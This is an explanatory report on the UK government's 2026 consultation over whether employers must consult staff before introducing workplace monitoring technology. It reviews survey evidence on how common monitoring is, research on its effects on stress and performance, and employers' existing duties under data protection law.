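# The UK proposal to make employers consult staff before introducing workplace monitoring technology

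## What is the UK government considering, and where does the plan stand?

Workplace monitoring technologies are digital tools that let employers gather and use information about the people who work for them, such as GPS units in delivery vans or programs that log keystrokes on office laptops. Data protection, employment and equality law already limit how employers in Britain may use these tools, but no general rule requires employers to discuss a new tool with their staff before introducing it. In July 2026 the government asked the public whether there should be such a rule.

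The proposal to make employers consult staff before introducing workplace monitoring technology appears in *Make Work Pay*, a consultation paper that the Department for Business and Trade issued on 8 July 2026. The UK government uses consultation papers to invite comments from anyone on ideas it has not yet decided on. The public had until 11:59pm on 30 September to answer the paper's 68 questions. Any resulting measure would apply in England, Wales and Scotland, but not in Northern Ireland, where employment law is devolved.

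Ministers put forward three options. Option A is a statutory code of practice, which employment tribunals would take into account, though a breach would not in itself give a worker a claim. Option B is a duty to consult and negotiate. A new Act would require employers to discuss planned monitoring technology with a trade union or elected staff representatives, with the aim of reaching agreement. Option C is non-statutory government guidance, which would have no legal force of its own. Respondents could also favour a combination of options or none. The government writes that if the evidence does not show a clear problem, "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome". It adds that the list of options "does not indicate a settled government preference", and a banner on the paper's pages reads "not government policy".

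Labour promised a duty to consult in 2024, but the government's consultation paper lists it as one of three options and identifies no preferred approach. TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*, published on 7 August, opens with a summary warning that employers "may have to ask permission" before they bring in surveillance tools, and explains only later that the duty is one of three options. The headline roughly describes Option B, but "permission" is the wrong word, because even under that option the government does not propose to require agreement in all cases. *'Consult first' duty considered for use of employee monitoring tech*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, also leads with the duty, but then says that the government has no preferred approach. *Workplace surveillance technologies*, part of the law firm Osborne Clarke's guide to employment reforms, covers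 all three options in its detailed notes but opens with an expectation that a duty to consult will be among the results.

### What counts as monitoring technology

The UK government defines monitoring technology as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers and their activities, or to make decisions based on that information. This includes cameras, as well as software that does not itself monitor anyone but uses last week's output to assign next week's shifts. The definition applies whether someone works on a factory floor, at home or through an app. Labour previously used the term "surveillance technologies", but ministers have dropped it because, they say, the tools now do more than watch.

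In its questionnaire, the government asks respondents which of six kinds of monitoring take place where they work. The six are tick-box options followed by an "other" box, so they illustrate the definition without limiting it.

| Kind of monitoring | An example | What the tool records |
|---|---|---|
| Location and movement tracking | A GPS unit in a delivery van | Where the van is through the day, and so how long each stop lasts |
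| Digital activity monitoring | A keystroke logger on an office computer | Which keys a worker presses, and when |
| Biometric access or verification | A fingerprint reader at a factory gate | Whose finger touched it, and at what time |
| Health and physiological monitoring | A wristband for people on long shifts | The wearer's heart rate |
| Individual video monitoring | A driver-facing camera in a lorry cab | The driver's face and movements on the road |
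| Automated performance evaluation | Scoring software in a warehouse | Tasks finished per hour, which the software turns into a score |

A definition this wide covers many tools that people would not ordinarily call monitoring. Mondaq's *Make Work Pay*, a legal briefing for employers, lists as arguable cases a desk-booking system, a printer that releases documents when someone taps a badge, and the Microsoft Teams status indicator that shows whether a colleague is available. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, adds payroll and scheduling software in *Getting workplace monitoring technology right*. The breadth does little harm if the outcome is guidance, because employers can ignore advice about such tools. Under a legal duty, they would have to work out whether each borderline tool required them to open talks before using it. The government has evidently seen this problem,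 because it asks whether a duty should apply only to high-risk tools.

Automated performance evaluation differs somewhat from the other tools in the table because it can run on the data they collect, without gathering anything new. It also overlaps with management. The government uses the term algorithmic management for software that supports or replaces a manager's tasks, such as allocating shifts, rating productivity or producing a risk score for each member of staff. Typically the software makes recommendations and a human manager decides. A solely automated decision is one that a computer system makes without meaningful human involvement, and it could concern shifts, promotion, disciplinary penalties or dismissal.

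The boundary between algorithmic management and solely automated decisions depends on what the human does. Suppose scoring software in a warehouse lists the ten slowest workers each week. A supervisor who looks into each case and removes one worker who was slow because they were training a new recruit is practising algorithmic management. If the supervisor instead approves all ten warnings without reading them, the decisions are in substance solely automated, because the government treats human oversight that is token or not exercised in good faith as no oversight. This matters legally because data protection law attaches specific safeguards to solely automated decisions with serious effects on people.

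The government wants views on all kinds of workplace monitoring technology, whether or not they use artificial intelligence (AI). A duty or code on these lines would therefore cover many AI systems but would not be limited to them. The government defines AI as digital systems that can perform tasks people commonly think require intelligence, such as recognising patterns or supporting decisions. Employers are building more AI into monitoring, especially where there is too much data for a person to read, but many tools rely on simple data collection or fixed rules. A van's location log needs no AI, and neither does a rule that flags anyone who clocks in more than five minutes late.

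### Consulting, negotiating, and the people who would do it

The government is consulting the public on whether employers should consult their staff. It takes its definitions of workplace consultation and negotiation from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations and helps to settle disputes. Consultation means that the employer talks and listens to staff about issues and changes that affect the workforce. An employer that has consulted properly may still go ahead with its original plan. Negotiation is discussion between the employer and employees or their representatives with the aim of reaching a documented agreement. The two sides may not reach one, and under Option B, as the government outlines it, the employer would remain responsible for deciding which technology to adopt.

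The employer would consult the recognised union if there is one. A recognised union is a trade union that the employer bargains with over matters such as pay, either by agreement or because a public body has ordered it to. Many people belong to a union that their employer does not recognise. Where there is no recognised union, the employer could instead consult representatives elected by staff. If an employer ignored the duty, the remedy would come from an employment tribunal, a judicial body that hears workers' claims against employers, such as those over unfair dismissal or discrimination, and can order compensation.

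The number of people the proposal would cover also depends on the term "limb (b) worker". British law divides people who work into employees, workers and the self-employed. National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status* explains that employees have the strongest statutory rights and workers form a middle category. Limb (b) workers belong to that middle category. They are named after paragraph (b) of the definition of "worker" in the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers someone who has contracted to do work personally for another party, but who is not an employee and does not run a business that has that party as its customer. Uber drivers are the best-known example, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were limb (b) workers.

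The government says that a duty would apply most straightforwardly to employees, and it asks whether to extend it to limb (b) workers or further. The answer matters because people who take jobs through apps are often the ones monitoring technology affects most. On 14 October 2026 the government opened a separate consultation on employment status, which runs until 8 January 2027, but it has not proposed to replace the three existing categories.

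### From a promise to an open question

Proposals to give workers a say before monitoring begins predate the present government. In May 2023 Mick Whitley, then a Labour MP, introduced a bill that would have made employers consult staff and unions before bringing AI into the workplace. It was a ten-minute rule bill, which MPs use mostly to start a debate and which rarely becomes law. On 7 August 2023 the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee finished a year-long inquiry into internet-connected devices. In its recommendation on what it called smart workplaces, the committee said employers should monitor staff only "in consultation with, and with the consent of, those being monitored" (quoted by the trade union Prospect in *It’s vital workers are informed about, and involved in designing, workplace monitoring*, 2023).

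According to Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee*, the MPs justified their recommendation by citing the imbalance of power between employer and employee. Two academic witnesses, Asieh Tabaghdehi and Matthew Cole, had told them that in workplaces such as warehouses, devices that tracked time and movement to raise productivity left workers alienated and more anxious. Cole added that employees had few ways to seek redress. This expert testimony did not measure how often such things happen, and the committee seems to have recognised that, since in the same recommendation it asked the government to commission research on automated and data-collecting systems at work.

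Requiring consent would give workers more power than consultation or negotiation, because a worker could stop the monitoring by refusing. But another chapter of the same report, on the UK Parliament website, includes evidence of a weakness in relying on consent. The campaign group Big Brother Watch told the committee that a court in Marseille ruled in 2020 against facial recognition at two high schools, partly because the pupils were in too unequal a position for their consent to count. An employee whose manager asks for consent is hardly better placed to refuse. Labour's approach partly addresses this by having a union or elected representative deal with the employer, but individual workers would lose their veto.

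That approach appeared in the Plan to Make Work Pay, the programme of employment reform that Labour took into the 2024 general election. In the foreword to the consultation paper, ministers restate the commitment that introducing surveillance technology into a workplace should be "subject to consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" from trade unions, or from elected staff representatives where there is no union. Employers would have to seek agreement, but the wording does not require them to reach it. The commitment covers only the introduction of a tool. In 2026 the government also asked whether significant changes, such as putting an existing tool to a new use, should trigger fresh talks.

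After winning the election, Labour moved quickly on much of the plan, but not on the monitoring proposal. In October 2024, ministers introduced the Employment Rights Bill and the UK government published *Next Steps to Make Work Pay* (2024). *Next Steps to Make Work Pay* calls the bill the first phase of the plan and lists its main contents, including protection from unfair dismissal, limits on zero-hours contracts, stronger sick pay and a new enforcement body, the Fair Work Agency. The list does not include monitoring technology, and a separate section covers reforms that the government meant to pursue outside the bill. The bill became the Employment Rights Act 2025, and Osborne Clarke confirm that the Act does not include the monitoring measure.

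The government left the measure out of the Act but did not drop it. On 30 September 2025 Lord Leong, answering a written question about employee monitoring for the business department in the House of Lords, said the government had "committed to making" the introduction of these technologies subject to consultation and negotiation, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). He did not suggest a code or guidance as an alternative. About nine months later, the same department was asking the public whether it should intervene at all.

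What happened in between is largely unknown to the public, but the British Retail Consortium (BRC), the trade association for retailers, told its members in the week the consultation paper came out that there had been "initial plans for Option A to be presented as the lead proposal". The BRC was in a position to know, since according to its *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* it had been discussing the proposals with government since the summer of 2025. However, it is the only source for this account, and it represents employers, on whom a duty would fall. The consultation paper offers some circumstantial support. Officials had already identified the section of the 1992 trade union act under which a minister could issue the code, but they left nearly everything about the duty open, including what would trigger it and whom it would protect. If the BRC's account is right, ministers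 were at one stage leaning towards the code, which is nearly the opposite of what the August headlines suggested.

Neither of the milder options seems to fulfil the 2024 commitment. The UK government accepts that a code would not make consultation compulsory, and guidance could not do so either. A code could promote consultation as good practice, but reading "should be subject to" as meaning only that strains the words and fits poorly with Lord Leong's answer. Ministers have not disowned the commitment, and they repeat it in the foreword a few paragraphs before asking whether regulation is necessary. The ambition to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of large economies, set out between those two passages, may explain some of the hesitation. The government concedes elsewhere in the paper that a duty could deter employers from adopting useful technology.

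### After the change of prime minister

Kate Dearden, minister for employment rights and consumer protection, and Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI and online safety, signed that foreword. Britain got a new prime minister in July 2026, with Labour still in office. On 22 July, within a fortnight of the foreword, the prime minister reorganised the departments behind the paper, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was to have worked with the business department on monitoring. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI taskforce, based alongside the prime minister's staff, now leads it. Online safety went to an enlarged culture department.

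The business department kept responsibility for monitoring after it was renamed, and techUK used the new name for the consultation's owner in October. The people who would have to write a duty to consult therefore now work in a different part of government from those in charge of AI strategy, who are closer to the prime minister. That might count against an option that could slow adoption. It might equally make no difference, since the new leadership let the consultation run its full course to 30 September.

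The government said it would analyse the replies and publish a response, but it set no date and had not published one by early December 2026. Some of those who replied have made their arguments public. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) covers the submission from the Communication Workers Union, which blames monitoring for stress and lost trust, while techUK warns that new legal duties would deter investment. On 12 November, Legal 500's *Workplace Data Privacy And AI Update No. 8, October 2026* (2026) reported only that the government "has consulted" on its options. The government was still considering them on 3 December, when Compliance Week published Hodge's *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (2026).

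The government has responded to other consultations on employment law. Stephenson Harwood's *Consultations Galore! Headlines For Employers* (2026), a law firm's round-up from early November, covers a September response on flexible working and another on protection from dismissal for new mothers, with both sets of changes due in October 2027. The government had already decided to make those changes and was consulting on the details, whereas it has not yet decided whether to act on monitoring. A legal duty to consult staff would need a new Act of Parliament, which the government expects to take longer than a code or guidance. In December 2026, an employer installing keystroke logging is subject to the same consultation rules as before the government published its paper.

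## How common is workplace monitoring in Britain, and what does it do to workers?

Whether Britain needs a new rule on monitoring technology depends partly on how many workers the technology affects and how badly. In its consultation paper, the UK government concedes that the extent of monitoring is unclear. It cites estimates from 20% to 85%, and suggests that they vary because of differences in definitions, sectors and what people know about their own workplace. That explanation is correct but incomplete. The government also reports that monitoring rose from one in five employers in 2023 to one in three organisations in 2025, but the two surveys it relies on cannot show that monitoring increased.

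### Why estimates run from 20% to 85%

The lowest figure is probably rounded from a survey for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In August 2023 the polling company Survation asked 1,012 adults whether they believed a current or former employer had monitored them in any of nine ways, such as recording when they clocked in or tracking their location, and 19% said they did (ICO, 2023). The government supports the 85% figure with a link to TechRadar's *85% of UK employers admit to spying on their employees*, which covers a survey of 1,000 employers and 1,000 employees by ExpressVPN, a company that sells software for hiding internet activity.

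Other surveys fall in between. The Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a professional body, polled more than 900 managers in 2025. According to Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025), 36% said their organisation monitored the online activity of on-site staff, 32% said so of hybrid teams and 30% of remote staff. Prospect's *New protections needed to stop employer surveillance of remote workers* (2021) puts the share of monitored workers at 32%, based on an Opinium poll for the union. That figure covers a wide category, which LabourList's *Surveillance isn’t new* (2022) describes as "some form of digital monitoring". The figure is much higher in a 2026 survey by Owl Labs, which sells video-conferencing equipment. According to ITPro's *Big Brother is watching*, 59% of UK employees in that survey said their employer monitored them closely.

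| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, August 2023 | 1,012 UK adults | Belief that a current or former employer had monitored them | 19% | Regulator |
| CMI, published September 2025 | Over 900 UK managers | Their organisation monitors staff online | 30% to 36%, depending on where staff work | Professional body for managers |
| Prospect, November 2021 | 2,424 UK workers | Some form of digital monitoring at work | 32% | Trade union |
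| Owl Labs, 2026 | UK employees, in a survey of 8,000 workers worldwide | Their employer monitors them closely | 59% | Vendor of meeting equipment |
| ExpressVPN, employers | 1,000 UK employers | They use some form of online monitoring | 85% | Vendor of privacy software |
| ExpressVPN, employees | 1,000 UK employees | Suspicion that their employer tracks their hours, productivity or location | 45% | Vendor of privacy software |

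Estimates of how common monitoring is can nearly double depending on whether a survey asks employers or employees. In ExpressVPN's *UK survey*, 85% of employers said they monitored staff, but only 45% of employees suspected it. Presumably some employees were monitored without knowing. The two percentages also measure different things, since a company that monitors one team of ten counts as an employer that monitors staff even if its other 500 workers are not monitored.

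The results depend just as much on which tool is counted. Of the employers ExpressVPN surveyed, 54% tracked active working hours, 36% tracked the websites staff visited and 15% logged keystrokes. The 85% figure in particular is open to doubt. ExpressVPN advertises its product among the results, as a way for employees to reclaim some privacy. The figure is also hard to reconcile with a 2022 survey of over 2,000 bosses by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, and a software firm, in which 39% thought no measure for collecting information on regular home workers was acceptable. Companies may well do things that individual bosses dislike, and the CIPD asked only about home workers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that ExpressVPN either used a very broad question or reached an unusual set of employers.

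The ICO's 19%, on the other hand, is probably too low. Of the people who believed an employer had monitored them, 40% mentioned timekeeping and access. That is less than 8% of all adults, and it is hard to believe that so few people in Britain have ever clocked in or swiped a badge at work. Perhaps many respondents did not think of a time clock as monitoring, even though the question listed it. A survey that asked EU workers about their working conditions found far higher figures. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that, of more than 70,000 people surveyed in 2024 and 2025, 37% said their employer tracked their working hours and 36% said it monitored when they came and went.

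The CMI's figure is a share of managers, although Personnel Today reported it as a third of UK employers. It probably overstates the share of employers that monitor, because large organisations have more managers, and managers at larger private-sector employers reported monitoring more often. It may be a better guide to the share of workers affected, because large organisations also have more workers. The greater uncertainty is that many managers did not know what tracking their employer did. ITPro's *The rise of 'bossware' means workers have nowhere to hide from management* reports that they were nearly as numerous as those who said their employer monitored staff. If some of their employers also monitor, the true share of managers whose employer does so is higher than a third.

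Owl Labs' 59% depends on what people understand by "closely", since someone can feel closely monitored by a manager who uses no software. TechRadar's *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* reports that the company also found 58% of employees believed their employer used AI monitoring tools. That figure reflects suspicion, and staff can rarely tell whether a tool contains AI.

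On a cautious reading, about a third of workers in Britain know that their employer monitors them digitally in some way. The share whose employer uses any tool covered by the government's wide definition, which includes time clocks and door badges, must be much larger. Monitoring is close to normal among people who find work through apps. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, surveyed online platform workers in Europe with the European Labour Authority. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* found that three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens. The UK government also believes that use is particularly high in ride-hailing, delivery and logistics. It says monitoring is spreading to retail, and links to a trade-press report about a staff performance app at the supermarket chain Morrisons.

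### Has monitoring grown since 2023?

The government writes that one in three organisations monitor employees' digital activity, "up from 1 in 5 employers in ICO research in 2023". These figures don't show whether monitoring has increased, because they come from surveys that asked different people different questions. The ICO asked the general public rather than employers, including people with no current job, what they believed any past or present employer had done. The CMI asked managers what their own organisation was doing now. Employment Law Worldview's *UK government issues consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, a legal blog post, repeats the government's claim and infers that uptake "is increasing swiftly".

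A poll by the union Prospect, which reported 32% in 2021, shows how arbitrary the comparison is. Setting that figure beside the ICO's would suggest that monitoring fell by 13 percentage points in two years, while setting it beside the CMI's would suggest that nothing has changed since the pandemic. Both conclusions would be at least as well founded as the government's.

There is better evidence of an earlier rise. Comparing its own polls, the union Prospect reported that the share of workers who were monitored rose from 24% in April 2021 to 32% that November, and the share of home workers monitored by camera rose from 5% to 13%. Infosecurity Magazine gives the later sample as 2,424 workers. An eight-point change between samples of that size is too large to attribute to chance, provided the wording stayed the same. But the period was unusual because many people were working from home. Monitoring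 may well have grown since 2023 too, but establishing that would require asking the same kind of people the same question twice.

### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, and two meta-analyses have averaged the results of many separate studies. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and experimental participants. It found more stress among monitored people and no evidence that monitoring improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and reached much the same conclusion.

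Both teams report their results as correlations. A correlation of 0 means that monitored and unmonitored people do not differ on average, and 1 or −1 would mean that monitoring accounted for all the differences between people. The table compares Siegel and colleagues' results with those in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and smaller version of the other analysis. That version covered 73 samples and 17,512 people.

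| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 (34 samples) | 0.19 (21 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (16 samples) | −0.02 (11 samples) |
| Performance | −0.01 (32 samples) | 0.05 (37 samples) |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 0.09 (11 samples) | Not analysed |
| Feeling that monitoring invades privacy | Not analysed | 0.34 (4 samples) |

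These effects are small, apart from the one on privacy. Suppose 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored workers fill in a stress questionnaire. If monitoring made no difference, the higher-scoring half would include about 50 workers from each group. With a correlation of 0.11, it would include about 54 monitored workers and 46 unmonitored ones. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42, and the 0.34 for privacy to about 64 to 36. A small average effect can still matter when a practice reaches millions of people, but it is not evidence that monitoring makes most workers ill.

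The average effect on performance is close to zero in both columns, and neither average is reliably different from zero. The 2020 version included a small positive result (0.11) for how well people carried out their assigned tasks, which is why the larger published analysis matters. Individual studies still disagree. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their own abilities. One survey of that size does not overturn an average from dozens of samples, but the average does hide differences between workplaces.

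Some of those differences relate to how the employer uses the data. Where the monitoring system gave workers feedback, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the correlation with stress was indistinguishable from zero and the correlation with satisfaction was −0.10. Monitoring was also more clearly associated with lower satisfaction where workers had performance targets (−0.25). This is awkward for employers, who usually rely on feedback and targets to turn monitoring into higher output. However, the comparison is between different studies, and workplaces that give automated feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways.

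It is uncertain how well these findings apply to Britain today. Of the studies that Siegel and colleagues collected, only four came from the UK, compared with 40 from the United States, and half dated from 2009 or earlier. Research in real workplaces has concentrated on call centres. A call handler whose supervisor could listen in in 2005 had a rather different experience from a home worker whose laptop scores each hour of activity in 2026.

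The effect on trust is harder to judge, because most of the British evidence is opinion. In the CMI's poll, 79% of managers who opposed monitoring said that it undermined trust. Opponents made up 42% of the sample, so the figure amounts to about a third of all managers, although Personnel Today at one point reports the 79% as if it described managers in general. In ExpressVPN's survey, 70% of employers said that monitoring improved trust, morale and productivity, while 35% of employees said it made them feel that their employer did not trust them. In the same survey, 18% of employees admitted to keeping unnecessary applications or websites open to look busy, and 11% to using a device such as a mouse jiggler, which moves the cursor to simulate activity. If such habits are common, they may help to explain why monitoring does so little for performance, since workers can raise the activity that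 the software records without doing any more work.

### Does monitoring cause the stress?

A correlation between monitoring and stress has at least three possible explanations. Monitoring may cause stress. Employers may install it mainly in jobs that were already stressful, such as those with tight delivery times. Or a third factor, such as distrustful management, may cause both.

Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers assign monitoring at random. Nearly all the laboratory studies in Siegel and colleagues' analysis were experiments, whereas nearly all the studies in real workplaces compared people who already had different jobs or employers. The laboratory studies found no average effect on stress (0.00), while the workplace studies found a correlation of 0.16. The evidence linking monitoring to stress therefore comes almost entirely from workplace studies, which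 are less able to show whether monitoring causes it.

Siegel and colleagues take this gap to mean that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect, which is plausible. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes with little at stake, whereas an employee whose score may count towards dismissal is under pressure every day. But the gap could also arise if part of the workplace correlation came from jobs that were already stressful. The data do not show how much of the 0.16 correlation is due to monitoring and how much to the jobs themselves.

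The analysis contains only three experiments in real workplaces. In one, airline captains used less fuel, most of all when they had a specific target to meet. This shows that measurement combined with a goal can change what skilled professionals do, at least when the goal is narrow and they control the outcome. It is weaker evidence about software that reduces a whole job to a score.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), a more recent experiment, criticises earlier research for relying on hypothetical scenarios, which rarely recreate the pressure of real-time observation. It found that workers managed by AI tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. This complicates the usual picture of resentful workers and suggests that surveys of morale could miss real harm to them. The finding concerns management by AI, though, and does not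 isolate the effect of monitoring.

The newest large study is Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, published on 29 October 2026. It uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitored their performance. Eurofound also looked at programs that allocate tasks or set working hours. Of the three uses, performance monitoring was the most consistently linked to poorer health and well-being.

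Eurofound then looked at employees who experienced both monitoring and job strain, meaning that they lacked the resources, such as autonomy and support, to meet the demands of their job. These employees reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict, though the agency describes this extra effect as small. The data come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether the monitoring or the strain came first. They do suggest that workers whose jobs are already hard have the most to lose from performance monitoring.

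The effects of monitoring may also depend on the country. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management in the EU went with less autonomy and more intense work. Almost all of the harm appeared in central and eastern member states, while results in western ones were generally neutral. The researchers attribute the difference to labour market institutions. That is plausible, but the two groups of countries also differ in industry and income. The data do not cover Britain, which could resemble either group.

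### How good is the evidence for benefits?

Ministers write that monitoring technology may improve health and safety, help identify misconduct and reveal training needs. There is less research on these benefits than on stress.

The most favourable figures for safety monitoring come from the 2020 version of Ravid and colleagues' analysis. In ten samples where the employer or experimenter monitored people for administrative or safety reasons, the correlation with task performance was 0.20, higher than for any other purpose with enough data. Attitudes were slightly positive too, so workers did not seem to resent it. However, the category combines police body-worn cameras with video that only documents how a job is done, and better task performance does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. A driver-facing camera that detects fatigue may well prevent crashes, but the analysis does not test that.

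Much of the evidence that monitoring reduces misconduct and fraud consists of managers' beliefs. Among supporters of monitoring in the CMI's poll, 56% said that it helped to prevent misuse of systems and 55% that it protected sensitive data. Siegel and colleagues found, if anything, slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers. This may be because staff retaliate against what they see as distrust, or because employers monitor more where they already have a problem. Monitoring may still help employers to detect misconduct, since they can use an access log to identify who copied a customer database even if monitoring doesn't make other staff more honest.

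This argument works best for narrow monitoring. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of research on staff who pose a security risk to their employer, argues that employers should focus on the people responsible for the risk. It also examines cases where productivity monitoring or biometric tools went beyond their stated purpose. Even on security grounds, then, it is hard to justify recording everyone's activity all day to catch a few people.

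Training is the benefit with the least evidence. Ravid and colleagues found only three samples that measured workers' attitudes to monitoring for development. The average was positive, at 0.20, but the margin of error ran from clearly negative to strongly positive. No study of such monitoring had measured stress. Siegel and colleagues found two samples on whether it improves performance, and the average effect was zero. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a review of the research, suggests that monitoring may help motivation in simple, repetitive work, but describes the evidence on motivation as inconsistent and calls for more research on complex jobs.

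### What British employers have done with the data

Averages don't show how employers use monitoring in decisions about individual workers. *Monitoring your teams* (Waller, 2025), an article for the CMI, gives an account from one employer, the financial services company Equiniti, which monitors activity on its network. Its chief people officer, Andrew Stephenson, recalled that the company had found an employee watching four hours of Netflix a night. The employee was working away from home at the company's request, and Stephenson decided that the viewing was fine. Managers were less relaxed about an employee who watched a cricket test match during an important training session.

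In both cases, the network data showed an employee streaming video. A manager had to supply the context that distinguished them, and a program that only flagged streaming would have treated the two employees alike. The first case also shows that monitoring a work network can reveal what people do in their evenings. Stephenson responds to the privacy concern by saying that Equiniti is "totally transparent about it with everyone". This is the employer's account, and the employees might give a different one.

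Attendance tracking collects far less revealing data but can have heavier consequences. Personnel Today reports that the accountancy firm PwC introduced a traffic-light dashboard to monitor how often employees come into the office, and that staff who breach its attendance policy could face formal sanctions. The bank HSBC warned staff that it would monitor attendance closely and link it to their variable pay. If the government required consultation only for high-risk tools, it would have to decide whether to judge risk by what a tool records or by how the employer uses the record.

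## What must an employer already do before monitoring staff?

Suppose an insurance company with 300 office staff and no recognised union suspects some home workers of claiming for hours they do not work. It plans to install keystroke logging on every laptop. The law already requires the company to justify the software, assess its risks and tell staff about it. The company must also ask staff for their views in some circumstances, but these are set by several narrower rules, some of which may never apply to it.

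Most of the requirements come from data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It protects anyone whose personal data an organisation uses, so it covers app-based drivers as well as employees. On 30 September 2026, a new body called the Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the data protection regulator, according to the culture department (DCMS) in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still goes by "ICO" and has the same core powers, according to National Law Review's *The ICO's New Name and Governance Structure*.

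### Purpose, lawful basis and sensitive data

An employer that wants to log keystrokes must first write down why and what it will do with the results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance for employers, *Data protection and monitoring workers*, rules out monitoring people "just in case".

The company must then identify at least one of six lawful bases, the grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. The ICO considers consent rarely valid at work because employers have power over staff. Workers must also be able to withdraw consent without being penalised, so anyone falsifying a timesheet could opt out of the monitoring. Adding a clause to the employment contract would not help, because the contract basis covers only what the employer needs to do to meet its own obligations, such as paying wages. A legal obligation can justify recording a lorry driver's hours, but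 no law obliges an insurer to count keystrokes. The bases for protecting life and for carrying out public tasks do not fit either.

That leaves "legitimate interests", the most flexible basis, which has three tests. The company needs a legitimate purpose, the logging must be necessary for that purpose, and the workers' interests must not override it. Checking timesheets is a legitimate purpose, but it is much harder to show that the logging is necessary. The ICO gives the example of an employer that finds a few remote workers starting later than they recorded, and responds by collecting automatic webcam images. It considers this likely to break the law, because the employer could check when people logged on and let them explain any discrepancy. The same reasoning counts against logging keystrokes to check timesheets.

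The insurer would have a stronger case if its purpose were one that log-on times cannot serve, such as spotting an intruder using a stolen account. An employer may put monitoring data to a new use, such as scoring productivity from security logs, only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, if people consent, or if the law clearly provides for it.

The ICO adds that legitimate interests may be the wrong basis if some workers would probably object once the employer explained the monitoring. Whether the logging is lawful can therefore depend partly on how staff would react, but the company may estimate their reaction instead of asking them.

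Keystroke logging can capture everything a person types, which may include special category data. The law protects this data more strictly. It includes health information, trade union membership, religious belief and biometric data used to identify people. An employer that is likely to collect such data, even by accident, needs both a lawful basis and a second legal ground, known as a condition. The ICO applies this rule to a bank that monitors all its email, since some messages will go to union representatives or occupational health staff. The rule also applies to an employer whose keystroke logger stores the text people type.

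None of the conditions that the ICO discusses for employers fits a general wish to measure productivity. One covers duties under employment law, such as keeping staff safe, and another covers substantial public interests, such as detecting crime. Explicit consent works only where staff can refuse without being disadvantaged, as when an employer offers a PIN code to anyone who would rather not log in with a fingerprint. The insurer could avoid much of the problem by choosing software that counts keystrokes without storing which keys people press, because this would reveal far less about them. It would still have to show that it needed the count.

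### The impact assessment, and what "where appropriate" means

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The ICO's examples of high-risk processing include keystroke monitoring, the use of workers' biometric data and monitoring that could cost someone money. The insurer should therefore assume it needs an assessment.

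Article 35 of the UK GDPR, published as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets the minimum content of a data protection impact assessment. The company must describe what it intends to do with the data and why. It must assess whether the logging is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to the people concerned, and set out how it will deal with those risks. The risks here would include capturing passwords and private messages, and giving a poor score to someone who spent the morning on the telephone. Typical safeguards would be deleting logs after a month and limiting who can read them.

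If the employer has a data protection officer, it must seek that person's advice. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before starting, and the law is firmer about this than about consulting staff.

Article 35(9) covers consulting the workforce: "Where appropriate, the controller shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives". The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, here the insurer, and the data subjects are its staff. "Shall" makes this a legal duty, but "where appropriate", which the article does not define, leaves the company to judge, at least at first, whether the duty applies. The duty is also subject to protecting commercial or public interests and the security of the processing, so an employer might argue that it could not reveal how its fraud detection works.

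Even where seeking staff views is appropriate, Article 35(9) sets no minimum period for doing so and does not specify what information staff must have before they comment. The employer may approach individuals or representatives, and has no duty to negotiate, reply to comments or change its plan. A short survey with a comment box might be enough to comply.

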